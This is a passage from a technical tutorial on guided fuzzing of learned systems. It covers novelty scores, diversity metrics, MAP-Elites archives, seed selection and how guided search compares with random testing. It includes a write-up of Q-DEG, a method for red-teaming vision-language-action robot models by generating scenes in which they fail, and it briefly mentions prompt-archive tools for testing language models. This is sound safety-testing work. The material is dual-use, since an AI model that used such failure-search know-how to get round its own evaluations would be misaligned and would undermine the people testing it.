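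The usual remedy is to divide each axis by its spread in pilot runs, such as the standard deviation. This gives every axis a similar influence, which is reasonable if the tester has no reason to prefer one. But if the car almost never stops in the pilot, dividing by the tiny spread of its standstill time makes measurement noise look like new behaviour. Dividing by a range that the tester considers important, such as ten metres of gap, avoids this. The chosen scale should stay fixed during the campaign, because changing it means recomputing every stored score and resetting the threshold.

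Rescaling an axis cannot help if equal steps along it differ in importance. A change in the gap from 0.5 to 1.5 metres matters a great deal to a tester and a change from 15 to 16 metres hardly matters, but both count the same in the distance between behaviours. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) found that mismatches between the distance and the local structure of the behaviour space biased what novelty search explored. Taking the logarithm of the gap would be one way to give more weight to changes in small, dangerous gaps.

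### Why many dimensions blur the distances

A longer descriptor can distinguish more behaviours, but it may also leave all runs at nearly the same distance from each other. A squared distance is a sum with one term per number in the descriptor. If the terms are independent and similar in size, large and small ones tend to offset each other, so the total varies less relative to its average as the descriptor gets longer. If the numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 84 per cent of its average for a descriptor of two numbers and 12 per cent for a descriptor of a hundred.

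Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a more general result. Let $d_m$ be the distance between a new point and a stored one in $m$ dimensions, and let $p$ be any fixed positive number. If

$$\lim_{m\to\infty} \mathrm{var}\left(\frac{d_m^{\,p}}{E[d_m^{\,p}]}\right) = 0$$

then, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that the farthest stored point is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times as far away as the nearest approaches 1. The dimensions need not be independent of each other for this to happen. Beyer and colleagues observed the effect with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. As *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out, the theorem concerns the ratio, and the difference between the two distances need not shrink to zero. For a fuzzer, the ratio matters because a little noise can then change which neighbour is nearest and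 whether a run passes the threshold.

Long descriptors can still be useful despite the theorem. If all the dimensions repeat the same information, the points lie on a line, so the problem is one-dimensional. Distances can also keep their contrast when the data form separate clusters and the new point falls inside one. Lehman and Stanley tried a descriptor of 400 numbers, made by recording the robot's position 200 times, and the search still solved the maze without a significant loss of speed. This probably worked because successive positions on a path depend closely on each other. A list of 400 unrelated measurements might give quite different results.

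Beyer and colleagues advise checking the contrast between nearest and farthest distances on a sample. A tester can take a hundred pilot runs and compare each run's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the farthest run. If the nearest distance is typically 90 per cent of the farthest, the score contains little information, and the tester should drop some measurements or compress the descriptor before setting a threshold.

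### Setting the threshold from pilot runs

A run counts as new if its distance score exceeds a threshold. Thresholds do not carry over between studies. Lehman and Stanley started at 6.0 for the maze and 1.0 for a walking robot, but these values are not comparable because the two descriptors had different units and lengths.

The pilot runs that tested the descriptor for repeatability can set a lower limit for the threshold. Suppose that 95 per cent of the repeated runs of one seed lie within 0.04 of each other. With a threshold below 0.04, noise would count as new behaviour. Suppose also that few pairs of runs that a person would call different, such as a late brake and a long wait, lie closer than 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 is between the two figures, and would keep y and reject x. If the two ranges overlap, no threshold will work well, and the tester needs a better descriptor.

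A threshold of 0.01 would keep x, y and many exact replays. The corpus would then grow almost as fast as the number of runs, and choosing a seed from it would be little better than choosing one blindly. Odena and Goodfellow reject counting every distinct activation vector as new because most inputs trivially produce one. Their tool still stores an input twice if two runs of it give different coverage. A threshold of 0.4 would reject both x and y. The corpus would stop growing early, and the fuzzer would keep mutating its starting seeds and throw away intermediate steps, such as the run in which the car first stopped halfway across the junction.

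Before a long campaign, the tester can pass a few hundred pilot runs through the rule in order and plot the size of the corpus. A line that rises almost straight suggests that the threshold is too low, and one that is flat almost from the start suggests that it is too high. The nearest-distance rule also limits how large the corpus can grow. All kept runs lie more than the threshold apart, so circles drawn around them with a radius of half the threshold cannot overlap. When both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the corpus can hold at most about 150 runs with a threshold of 0.1, and about 13,000 with a threshold of 0.01.

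Some programs adjust the threshold as they run. Gomes and colleagues describe the original rule in novelty search, which raises the threshold by a fixed percentage if too many behaviours entered the archive during a recent period and lowers it if none did. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) explains that a lower threshold produces a larger archive, which detects finer differences but takes longer to search. In a fuzzer, once the search has found every behaviour it can reach, automatic lowering could reduce the threshold until the archive accepts noise as new behaviour. The tester can prevent this by setting a minimum threshold at the noise level measured in the pilot.

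### Scores that change during the campaign

A run's distance score depends on what the fuzzer has stored so far. Suppose a run at (0.62, 0.22) finishes soon after the fuzzer adds y to the archive. Its nearest distance is 0.03, but would have been 0.34 without y. If the archive only grows, a run's nearest distance and its mean distance to $k$ nearest neighbours can fall but never rise. A drop in the average score over ten hours may therefore reflect a fuller archive as much as less interesting tests.

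Stored scores also go out of date. If the fuzzer prefers seeds that scored highly when they entered the corpus, it will still treat y as isolated after fifty similar runs have joined it. Recomputing the scores now and then corrects this, but takes more computation as the archive grows. Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, and their search solved the maze in all 40 runs with no significant loss of speed. But removing an old entry can raise the scores of behaviours near it, so a familiar behaviour can count as new again.

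Novelty search compares a behaviour with the current population as well as the archive, so scores can rise and fall as the population moves. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) proposes that this pushes the search into unexplored areas at first and later back into explored ones, since their density is never perfectly even. Scores also change in *BR-NS* (2021), which has no archive. It scores novelty by how much two networks' encodings of a behaviour disagree, and this changes as the networks learn. A fixed grid is steadier because a run always belongs to the same cell, although that cell is no longer empty after the first run lands in it.

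### How varied a whole set is

The scores above rate one run at a time. To describe a whole campaign, a tester assigns each failure to a kind and counts the failures of each kind. Suppose a fuzzer finds ten failures at the junction: eight crashes with the van, one with a bus and one lane departure. If the tester's grouping has only these three kinds, coverage (the share of kinds with at least one failure) is 3/3, even though eight of the ten failures are of the same kind.

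Entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread. If $p_i$ is the share of failures belonging to kind $i$, and $S$ is the number of kinds,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i$$

with kinds that have no failures contributing zero. The shares 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give $H \approx 0.64$. Dividing by $\ln 3$, the value for a perfectly even split, gives a normalised entropy of about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

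Hill numbers, which come from ecology, convert such shares into an effective number of kinds:

$$D(q) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ sets how much weight goes to common kinds. At $q = 0$, every kind present counts equally and $D(0) = 3$. The formula is undefined at $q = 1$, but its limit there is $e^H$, which is about 1.9 here. At $q = 2$, common kinds dominate and $D(2)$ is about 1.5. A $D(1)$ of 1.9 is easier to interpret than a normalised entropy of 0.58, because it means the ten failures have the same entropy as an even split over 1.9 kinds.

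$D(1)$ rewards evenness, which a tester doesn't always want. Five van crashes and five bus crashes have a $D(1)$ of 2.0, slightly higher than the original set's 1.9, even though they include no lane departure. Adding 90 more van crashes to the original set would reduce its score to about 1.1, even though it would still contain every failure that a developer could repair. Coverage never falls when the fuzzer finds more failures, so it is the better measure when one example of each kind is enough. But it can't distinguish a kind that the fuzzer finds routinely from one that it found once by luck.

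All these measures depend on how failures are grouped. If the eight van crashes are split into two kinds with four failures each, $D(1)$ rises from 1.9 to 3.3 without any new tests. In *DreamTest* (2026), a study of trained control policies, the number of clusters affected which method looked best on a simulated car. Several rival methods covered more kinds of failure than DreamTest when there were few clusters, but fewer when there were many. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) limits the choice by adding clusters only if a measure of their separation improves by at least 20 per cent. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) repeats the clustering ten times and averages the results, because the clustering involves chance.

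BeDivFuzz, the fuzzer for ordinary Java programs, shows what Hill numbers add to coverage. Nguyen and Grunske treat each branch of the code as a species, and its abundance is the number of distinct traces that ran it. One trace can therefore count towards many branches, whereas each crash at the junction belonged to one kind. They write

$$B(q) = \left(\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} C(b)^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

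where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of covered branches and $C(b)$ is the relative count for branch $b$. Their definition lists the values of $C$ as whole numbers, but the formula gives an effective number only if they are shares that add up to one. $B(0)$ is ordinary branch coverage.

Nguyen and Grunske compared two versions of BeDivFuzz with three other tools on six programs, in 30 one-hour sessions for each. Both versions had significantly higher $B(1)$ and $B(2)$ than all three other tools on four of the programs. On two of those four, Rhino and Closure, the random generator Quickcheck covered more branches but ran them much less evenly. Quickcheck's $B(1)$ on Closure fell slightly over time, perhaps because it kept repeating the most common behaviour.

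The more even testing did not find more crashes. In 24-hour sessions, BeDivFuzz and Quickcheck each found eight kinds of crash, counted by program and type of error, and the coverage-guided fuzzer Zest found nine. Quickcheck was faster than both versions of BeDivFuzz on seven of the eight kinds they shared. It found one crash in Closure in about three minutes on average, while BeDivFuzz took roughly eight to eleven hours. This may be partly because recording coverage slows each run by a factor of 10 to 100. Nguyen and Grunske also suggest that controlled mutations can miss odd cases that completely random ones produce. Similarly, in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a quality-diversity method produced tests with low entropy but found many failures, because it concentrated on mutating the failures it already had.

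## Deciding which tests to keep and mutate

A fuzzer that keeps every new behaviour collects mostly harmless ones. At the junction, the car can wait for ten seconds or forty, creep forward or take the turn unusually wide without endangering anybody. But a fuzzer that keeps only the tests closest to failure tends to fill its corpus with variations of the same few. Once it has found a near miss with the van, slightly altered copies of that scenario usually score higher than a first attempt at something else.

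The narrowing does not always happen. *Dynasto* (2026) reports that a genetic algorithm, which breeds new driving scenarios from the best earlier ones, found slightly more clusters of failures on average than random search, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Combining novelty and closeness to failure

Suppose the fuzzer has finished three runs and given each a diversity score and a failure score, where a failure score of 1 means a collision.

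| Run | What happened | Diversity score | Failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A near miss with the van, much like earlier ones | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Q | The car waits for a minute at an empty junction | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| R | The car stops halfway across and a bus passes close by | 0.30 | 0.6 |

The simplest way to rank them is by a weighted sum, $wF + (1-w)N$, where $F$ is the failure score, $N$ the diversity score and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1. P comes first when $w = 0.5$, R when $w = 0.4$ and Q when $w = 0.2$, so the winner depends on the weight. Diversity scores also fall as the archive fills, so a fixed weight gradually turns the search into one for failures alone. And some good compromises can't win at any weight. If R had scored 0.2 for diversity and 0.4 for failure, either P or Q would always beat it, even though neither is better on both scores.

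BehAVExplor accepts a test if it is either new or closer to failure than its seed, so it doesn't need to weight the two scores against each other. With a novelty threshold of 0.1, Q and R enter the corpus as new, and P enters if its seed scored less than 0.9 for failure. The rule's weakness is that it compares each test only with its own seed, so a chain of near misses with failure scores of 0.85, 0.87 and 0.89 can enter one after another. Harmless novelties like Q also enter, and the rule never removes a test. The choice of which seed to mutate next therefore matters more, and BehAVExplor gives each seed an "energy" to guide that choice.

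Pareto selection keeps every test that no other test beats. One test beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Pareto selection keeps P, Q and R because in any pair of them, each test is better on one score. INDAGO-Nexus, a tool for testing trained control policies, uses this method to optimise diversity and the likelihood of failure together.

Suppose a fourth run, S, in which the car drifts out of its lane, scores 0.2 for diversity and 0.5 for failure. R scores higher on both, so Pareto selection discards S, although S may be the only lane departure so far and does not involve a bus. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, criticise their own earlier two-objective method, MOLE, on similar grounds. MOLE could lose the best solution yet of its type because that solution was neither among the best overall nor far from the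 others. Lehman and Stanley had tried to prevent this in 2011 by comparing each solution's performance only with that of its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. But their method then compared those relative scores across the whole population, so a small improvement in one region could still lose to a larger one elsewhere.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, makes competition entirely local by dividing the behaviour space into cells and keeping the best solution found in each. In testing, the solutions are tests, and a test scores higher the closer it comes to making the system fail. DeepHyperion, whose map of handwritten digits is an archive of this kind, was the first tool to apply the algorithm to testing learned systems. The search first runs some random tests and keeps the highest-scoring one in each cell. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell uniformly at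 random and runs a mutated copy of its test. The mutant enters the archive only if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the test already there.

For the junction, the failure score could be $1 - g/20$, where $g$ is the smallest gap to another vehicle in metres, or 0 if the gap is above 20 metres. The gap is then a poor axis, because a cell for large gaps could never contain a near miss. The tester might instead use the share of time spent standing still, split at 0.5, and the top speed, split at 30 km/h. This gives four cells, all empty at first.

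| Run | Share of time still | Top speed | Smallest gap | Failure score | What the archive does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 25 km/h | 12 m | 0.40 | Stores it: the cell (low, low) is empty |
| 2 | 0.3 | 20 km/h | 15 m | 0.25 | Discards it: run 1 scores higher in (low, low) |
| 3 | 0.6 | 15 km/h | 18 m | 0.10 | Stores it: the cell (high, low) is empty |
| 4 | 0.1 | 28 km/h | 4 m | 0.80 | Replaces run 1 in (low, low) |

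The archive ends with runs 3 and 4. An archive that kept only the two highest failure scores would have ended with runs 1 and 4, which show much the same behaviour. Run 3 stays even though it scored lower than the discarded run 2, and it is as likely as run 4 to become the next seed. The quality-diversity (QD) score, which is the sum of the scores in the filled cells, has risen from 0.40 to 0.90. It can rise when the search fills a new cell or finds a worse failure in an old one.

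In one experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites did significantly better than a conventional evolutionary search, Lehman and Stanley's local-competition method and random sampling, both in the best network found and in how well it filled the map. Random sampling filled the second-largest number of cells, ahead of the conventional search, which selected for performance alone. Mouret and Clune describe the data as preliminary. They also traced the ancestry of some of the stored networks and found that most had parents from nearby cells, but that over many generations their lineages crossed large parts of the map. This gives a fuzzer reason to keep a harmless run such as run 3, because a failure in another cell may eventually descend from it.

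Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus, a tool whose fitness function rewards distance between tests. They mapped failures by two driving behaviours, average distance from the lane's centre and variation in steering. In ten-hour sessions, DeepHyperion found failures in an average of 53.4 cells of the map, and DeepJanus in about five. However, DeepJanus found only 5.2 failures per session in total, and it is designed to find pairs of similar inputs that the system treats differently. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how archives compare with distance rewards in general.

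### What a grid imposes

Each cell holds one test, so if a crash with a bus and a crash with the van fall in the same cell, the archive keeps only one of them. Mouret and Clune's pseudocode replaces a stored test only when the new one scores higher. Every crash scores 1, so the first one found stays. A tester should therefore log all failures separately and use the archive only as a source of seeds.

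An empty cell may be one that the search has not reached or one that no test can reach. For example, no test can fill a cell that requires a car to reach 80 km/h and stand still for the whole run. The range of an axis may also be unknown in advance. DeepHyperion lets its map grow, so if the first two tests fall at positions (2, 3) and (5, 1), the map expands to cover the 12 cells from 2 to 5 on the first axis and 1 to 3 on the second. Mouret and Clune also describe a version that starts with large cells and later divides them, which delays the choice of cell size but doesn't remove it.

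Someone also has to supply the axes. *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, by Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, presents DeepTheia, a tool that derives them from the activations of a network's inner layers. It compresses the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and uses those directions as the axes. Independent assessors could make sense of the resulting groups of failing images in over 78 per cent of cases. The method saves expert effort, but the axes no longer have names, and the search still sorts tests into cells.

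### Archives without cells

Soft Quality-Diversity, which replaces cells with a smooth influence around each solution, also combines quality and variety in a single score. At any point $b$ of the behaviour space, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis take the strongest influence that any stored solution has there:

$$v(b) = \max_n f_n \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b-b_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f_n$ is the quality of solution $n$ (for a tester, its failure score), $b_n$ is its descriptor and $\sigma$ sets how far each solution's influence extends. The Soft QD score is the integral of $v$ over the whole space. Adding a solution never lowers the score, and adding one beside an equally good solution barely raises it. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the ordinary QD score on a very fine grid, up to a constant factor.

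The integral is hard to compute, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a simpler lower bound. Without its constant factor, the bound is

$$\sum_n f_n - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\, \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

The first term rewards quality, and the second subtracts a penalty for each pair of solutions that behave alike. This resembles a weighted sum, but the penalty applies to the whole set and is small for poor solutions, so they can improve before they have to spread out. For example, if two runs with a quality of 0.8 each behave identically, the bound is $1.6 - 0.8 = 0.8$, the same as for one run. At a distance of $\gamma$ it is about 1.31, and at $2\gamma$ about 1.59. The approximation fails when solutions crowd together. Three identical runs give $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$, although the exact score counts them as one run worth 0.8. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis argue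 that the error from ignoring groups larger than pairs shrinks as the solutions spread out.

On a mathematical test problem, SQUAD did slightly worse than the best grid-based methods with four behaviour dimensions and better with 16, though its lead over one of them in QD score was not significant. In an image-making task, raising the width $\gamma^2$ produced more varied but poorer images, so the tester must set the trade-off between variety and quality by choosing this width.

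The main obstacle to using SQUAD for fuzzing is that it needs gradients, which measure how a small change to a test would alter both the failure score and the descriptor. Few driving simulators or commercial language models supply them. None of the three benchmarks involved searching for failures. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compare the pairwise penalty to the repulsion in Stein variational gradient descent, a method for spreading sample points over a probability distribution. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) uses that method to generate hazardous driving scenarios.

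Dominated Novelty Search also uses no cells, and it needs no gradients. According to *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), the method scores each solution by its average distance to the three nearest solutions of equal or higher quality. It then ranks old and new solutions together and keeps the top ones, up to the archive's capacity. It drops a harmless run if more dangerous runs behave much like it, but keeps the run if its behaviour is far from all of theirs. Calamita and colleagues also tried mixing a second measure of crowding into the score, based on distance to a record of earlier solutions. This lowered the QD score on all three of their test problems, and giving the second measure more weight lowered it further.

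### Q-DEG: searching for environments in which a robot fails

Q-DEG is a current system that combines most of these parts. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The search keeps the instruction the same, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", and changes the simulated scene. It controls 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects and the light, the position and angle of the camera, and the colours of the background and reflections.

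A mutation can make the instruction false, for instance by moving the bowl to the far side of the table from the plate. Q-DEG then repairs the scene by solving a mixed-integer quadratic program to find the smallest change that brings the bowl back near the plate. The repaired scene is a usable test, whereas a fuzzer that only checked validity would have to discard the mutant.

The robot attempts each scene four times. The failure score is the share of attempts that fail, but a scene scores 0 if all four fail. Zhao and colleagues want scenes that are hard but possible, because they later train the model on its own successes. This rule is poor for someone who only wants to find failures, because the worst scenes score 0. With only four attempts, a hard but possible scene can also score 0. A scene with a true failure rate of 90 per cent does so about 66 per cent of the time ($0.9^4$).

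The descriptor is a policy embedding, meaning the activations of the model's last hidden layer before it produces an action. Q-DEG records these activations at the start of each of the four attempts, before the arm moves. It then averages them and compresses them from between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers to two, which keep about half of the variation. Two scenes with similar initial activations can therefore share a cell even if the arm later drops the bowl in one and knocks over the plate in the other.

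The two numbers place a scene in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Q-DEG maximises the sum, over all cells, of the highest failure score in each:

$$\sum_{\text{cell}} \max_{i \in \text{cell}} \hat{P}^{\text{fail}}(\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the list of 25 numbers for scene $i$ and $\hat{P}^{\text{fail}}$ is its failure score.

New scenes come from CMA-ES, an optimiser that keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the 25 numbers. It draws eight scenes, learns how good each one was, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. Rewarding only scenes that beat the record in their cell would give it little to learn from, because the failure score can take just four values and ties are common. Q-DEG therefore gives each cell a threshold $t$ that starts at 0. The reward is the failure score minus $t$, minus a penalty for the size of any repair. The threshold then rises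 a little:

$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1\max(\hat{P}^{\text{fail}}, t)$$

The first scene in a cell with a failure score of 0.75 earns 0.75, the second 0.675 and the third about 0.61. After 11 such scenes, the next would earn less than a scene in an untouched cell that fails one time in four. The search can therefore work on a promising cell for a while before moving on.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two other methods on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks and three robot models. The first method drew scenes at random from a fixed distribution close to the default settings. The second left out Q-DEG's diversity part and used CMA-ES to maximise the failure score alone. Each method had 3,200 attempts, enough for 800 scenes.

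All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which the robot failed some of the time. For two of the models, CMA-ES alone found about as many as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG's scenes were more varied for all three models, as measured by the distance between scene images in a separate vision network. For the strongest model, $\pi_{0.5}$, Q-DEG also found more failure scenes. This independent measure of variety is fairer than Q-DEG's own grid, but it captures differences in how the scenes look, not in how the robot fails.

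Drawing scenes uniformly from the whole permitted range did much worse. With $\pi_0$-FAST, the robot failed in nearly every scene, so this method produced none in which it sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded.

The researchers then trained each model further on its successful attempts in the scenes each method had found. They tested the resulting models on the default tasks and on held-back scenes from each of the three methods. The table gives the average success rate over these four sets, in per cent.

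| Model | Before further training | Random scenes | CMA-ES alone | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 52.2 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 79.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 67.2 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

The averages include scenes from Q-DEG itself, which may favour it. On the default tasks and the random scenes, which came from neither search, the models trained with Q-DEG still beat those trained with CMA-ES in every case, by 2 to 11 percentage points. The two searches found similar numbers of scenes for $\pi_0$-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, so the variety of Q-DEG's scenes is a plausible reason for the advantage in those two models. For $\pi_{0.5}$, Q-DEG also supplied more scenes to train on. The training lowered success on the default tasks by between 2.4 and 7.2 points. Zhao and colleagues also tried a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 attempts per model and task,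 and report that training with Q-DEG helped it reach the right bowl more consistently.

### Choosing the next seed

MAP-Elites gives every stored test the same chance of becoming a parent, which seems wasteful if some are more promising. Calamita and colleagues asked whether a search could recognise promising parents before they produced offspring. They ran Dominated Novelty Search on a simulated jointed arm and two walking robots, and recorded up to twelve properties of each parent, such as its quality and lineage depth (the number of generations since its first ancestor). They also recorded whether each offspring entered the archive and whether it was still there 1,000 generations later.

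Several properties predicted entering the archive and staying in it in opposite directions. For example, offspring were more likely to enter if their parent had a short lineage, but more likely to stay if it had a long one. A fuzzer that scores its seeds by how often their mutants are accepted could therefore favour seeds whose mutants soon drop out.

Knowing this did not improve the search. On one of the walking robots, the researchers favoured parents of high quality, another property associated with survival in the archive. When the most favoured parent was about seven times as likely to be picked as the least favoured, the QD score was almost the same as with equal chances (4.04 million against 4.02 million, in an archive of 4,096). When it was about 22,000 times as likely, the score fell by 64 per cent. The best solution was about as good as before, but the search covered only 52 per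 cent of the behaviour space instead of nearly all of it. Favouring either long or short lineages made no detectable difference.

These were standard benchmarks, not searches for failures, and an earlier result from testing suggests the opposite. In *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) changed DeepHyperion to prefer seeds whose earlier mutants had been added to the map. This version exposed significantly more failures for five of six pairs of axes and was up to 65 per cent more efficient. The two findings are compatible because a seed's record of past mutants is direct evidence that becomes available only after the fuzzer has mutated that seed. Calamita and colleagues found that such records helped predict which offspring would enter the archive, but did not use the records to choose parents.

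Survival in the archive also matters less to a tester than to a robot designer, because a crash that the fuzzer has logged remains a finding even if the archive later drops the test. A seed is therefore useful if its mutants expose a new failure, even if they stay in the archive only briefly. Giving every seed an equal chance of selection is a sensible default, and a mild preference for seeds with a good record is worth comparing with it. A strong preference risks bringing back the narrow search that the archive was meant to prevent.

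### Mutation size and restarts

The size of a mutation affects how much a mutant's behaviour differs from its seed's. Moving the van by ten centimetres will almost always produce the same behaviour again, which is useful for turning a near miss into a crash but not for filling new cells. Moving every vehicle at once produces a scenario that has little in common with its seed, so the fuzzer loses the benefit of starting from that seed. In Mouret and Clune's retina experiment, many good networks descended from a parent a medium distance away on the map, but none in their sample had a parent more than halfway across it. This suggests mixing small and larger changes. DeepHyperion draws the size of each change at random from a range, and for digits the largest is 60 times the smallest. A tester can check the mutation size by mutating a few dozen seeds several times each and counting how many mutants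 leave their parent's cell. If almost none do, the changes are too small for exploration.

A search can also stop making progress. When none of the eight new scenes earns a positive reward, Q-DEG picks a filled cell and restarts CMA-ES around the scene with the highest failure score in that cell. This preserves progress, but every restart begins somewhere the search has already been. Restarting from fresh seeds gives up that progress but may reach behaviours that mutating the old seeds would never have found. STELLAR-D, a tool for testing language-model applications, has a repopulation step that adds new tests during the search, while Rainbow Teaming keeps a MAP-Elites-style archive of prompts. With either kind of restart, the fuzzer should keep the archive and the failure log so that it doesn't spend the new session rediscovering old crashes.

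## Comparing the result with random testing

Descriptors, archives and rules for choosing seeds all take time that a tester could spend running more tests. Random testing needs no archive and no thresholds. A hundred computers can run it without exchanging information, whereas a hundred copies of a guided fuzzer must share an archive, or several of them will store the same behaviour as new. A random test is usually quicker too, but in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found that generating a fresh random input for an aircraft collision-avoidance system took longer than mutating an old one.

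Random testing also gives a direct estimate of how often the system fails. If 12 of 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios end in a crash, the estimated failure rate is 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.1 per cent. If a guided fuzzer reports 300 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 30 per cent mostly reflects how it chose its tests. If 1,000 random tests produce no crashes, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The estimates from random testing hold only for the distribution the tester sampled. For example, if half the scenarios had rain, the estimate describes driving where it rains half the time.

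A random tester mainly has to choose the distribution to draw inputs from, and that choice can decide a comparison. Some random testers draw uniformly from all permitted inputs, some stay close to ordinary use, and some apply blind mutations to a set of seeds, as Cheng and colleagues did with Apollo. In the Q-DEG experiments, drawing scenes close to the default settings worked far better than drawing them uniformly. Readers can't judge a claim that a method beat random testing without knowing which kind of random testing it was compared with.

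### How many kinds of failure random testing finds

Suppose each random test has a fixed probability $p_i$ of showing failure kind $i$, independently of the other tests. One test misses that kind with probability $1-p_i$, and $N$ tests all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^N$. Random testing therefore finds the kind at least once with probability $1-(1-p_i)^N$. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds found:

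$$E[K_N] = \sum_i \left(1-(1-p_i)^N\right)$$

The sum is correct even if some kinds tend to occur together, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) uses an equivalent formula, which it credits to Duran and Ntafos.

Take a system with three kinds of failure:

| Chance per test | Chance of finding it in 500 tests | Chance of finding it in 1,000 tests |
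|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 0.1% | 0.394 | 0.632 |
| 0.01% | 0.049 | 0.095 |
| Expected number of kinds | 1.44 | 1.73 |

If guidance doubles the time per test, the guided fuzzer runs 500 tests in the time random testing runs 1,000. Without a better chance per test, it would find about 0.29 fewer kinds on average. Guidance would roughly close that gap if it doubled every kind's chance per test, or if it raised the chance of the middle kind alone from 0.1 to about 0.23 per cent. If it made the two rarer kinds five times as likely per test, the fuzzer would find 2.13 kinds on average, well ahead of random testing.

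The handicap almost disappears when the budget is very large. The difference between running 50,000 tests and 100,000 is less than 0.01 kinds, because either number of tests will almost certainly find all three.

### When guidance should help

Guidance should help most when a rare failure is close to a more common behaviour that the fuzzer can detect as new or dangerous. Suppose a car crashes only if it stops halfway across a junction and a bus then cuts the corner. If each event happens in one random test in 100, independently of the other, random testing needs 10,000 tests on average to produce the crash. A guided fuzzer needs about 100 tests to produce the stop, and it saves that scenario as a seed to mutate. If half the mutants still make the car stop there, and one in 100 of those also makes the bus cut the corner, the fuzzer needs about 200 mutants to produce the crash, for a total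 of about 300 tests.

This calculation assumes that the fuzzer mutates only this seed. If the corpus holds 20 seeds, all picked equally often, and the other 19 were kept for their novel behaviour but never lead to the crash, the total rises to about 4,100 tests. With 100 seeds, of which still only one leads to the crash, it rises to about 20,100, twice as many as random testing needs.

Guidance should not help when failures are scattered, because tests similar to an unusual run are then no more likely to fail than any others. For example, a perception network might miss a van only at isolated combinations of light and angle. Guidance should also add little when failures are common, because random testing soon finds them. These are only expectations, and guidance can also fail to help when failures are rare and unevenly distributed. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that fuzzers did only as well as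 random testing on a simulated lunar lander with such failures.

### How much more a systematic test may cost

Early comparisons suggested that choosing tests systematically might gain little. As Böhme and Paul recount, Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes and tests at least one from each. Both methods found similar numbers of errors. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments with other settings, and partition testing did slightly better every time.

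Böhme and Paul extended the analysis to include the time each test takes. They divide the inputs into $k$ classes so that the inputs in a class either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. They compare random testing, which takes one unit of time per test and may sample the same class more than once, with an ideal systematic tester that takes $c$ units per test and never repeats a class. The model assumes that the set of inputs is finite, that the same input always gives the same result, and that nobody knows in advance which classes contain errors.

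In one of their examples there are 1,000 classes of equal size, 15 of them contain errors, and a systematic test costs twice as much as a random one. After 800 units of time, the systematic tester has found 6 errors on average and random testing about 8. At 1,600 units both have found 12, and from then on the systematic tester leads. For equal classes and a budget of $n$ units, the highest cost at which it still keeps up is

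$$c_0 = \frac{n}{k\left(1-(1-1/k)^n\right)}$$

which is 2 for $n = 1{,}600$. A longer campaign justifies a more expensive test, since random testing spends more and more of its time on classes it has already seen.

They also derive a limit on how long a systematic test can take if the tester wants to cover a share $x$ of the input space as quickly as possible. If $x$ is at least about 63 per cent, a systematic test may take at most about $1/(ex(1-x))$ times as long as a random one, whatever the program. For 90 per cent coverage this is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than about 41. In their simulations, systematic tests often had to be considerably faster than this limit. But they could be much slower and still compete with random tests when there were a few huge classes and very many tiny ones, because random tests kept landing in the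 huge ones.

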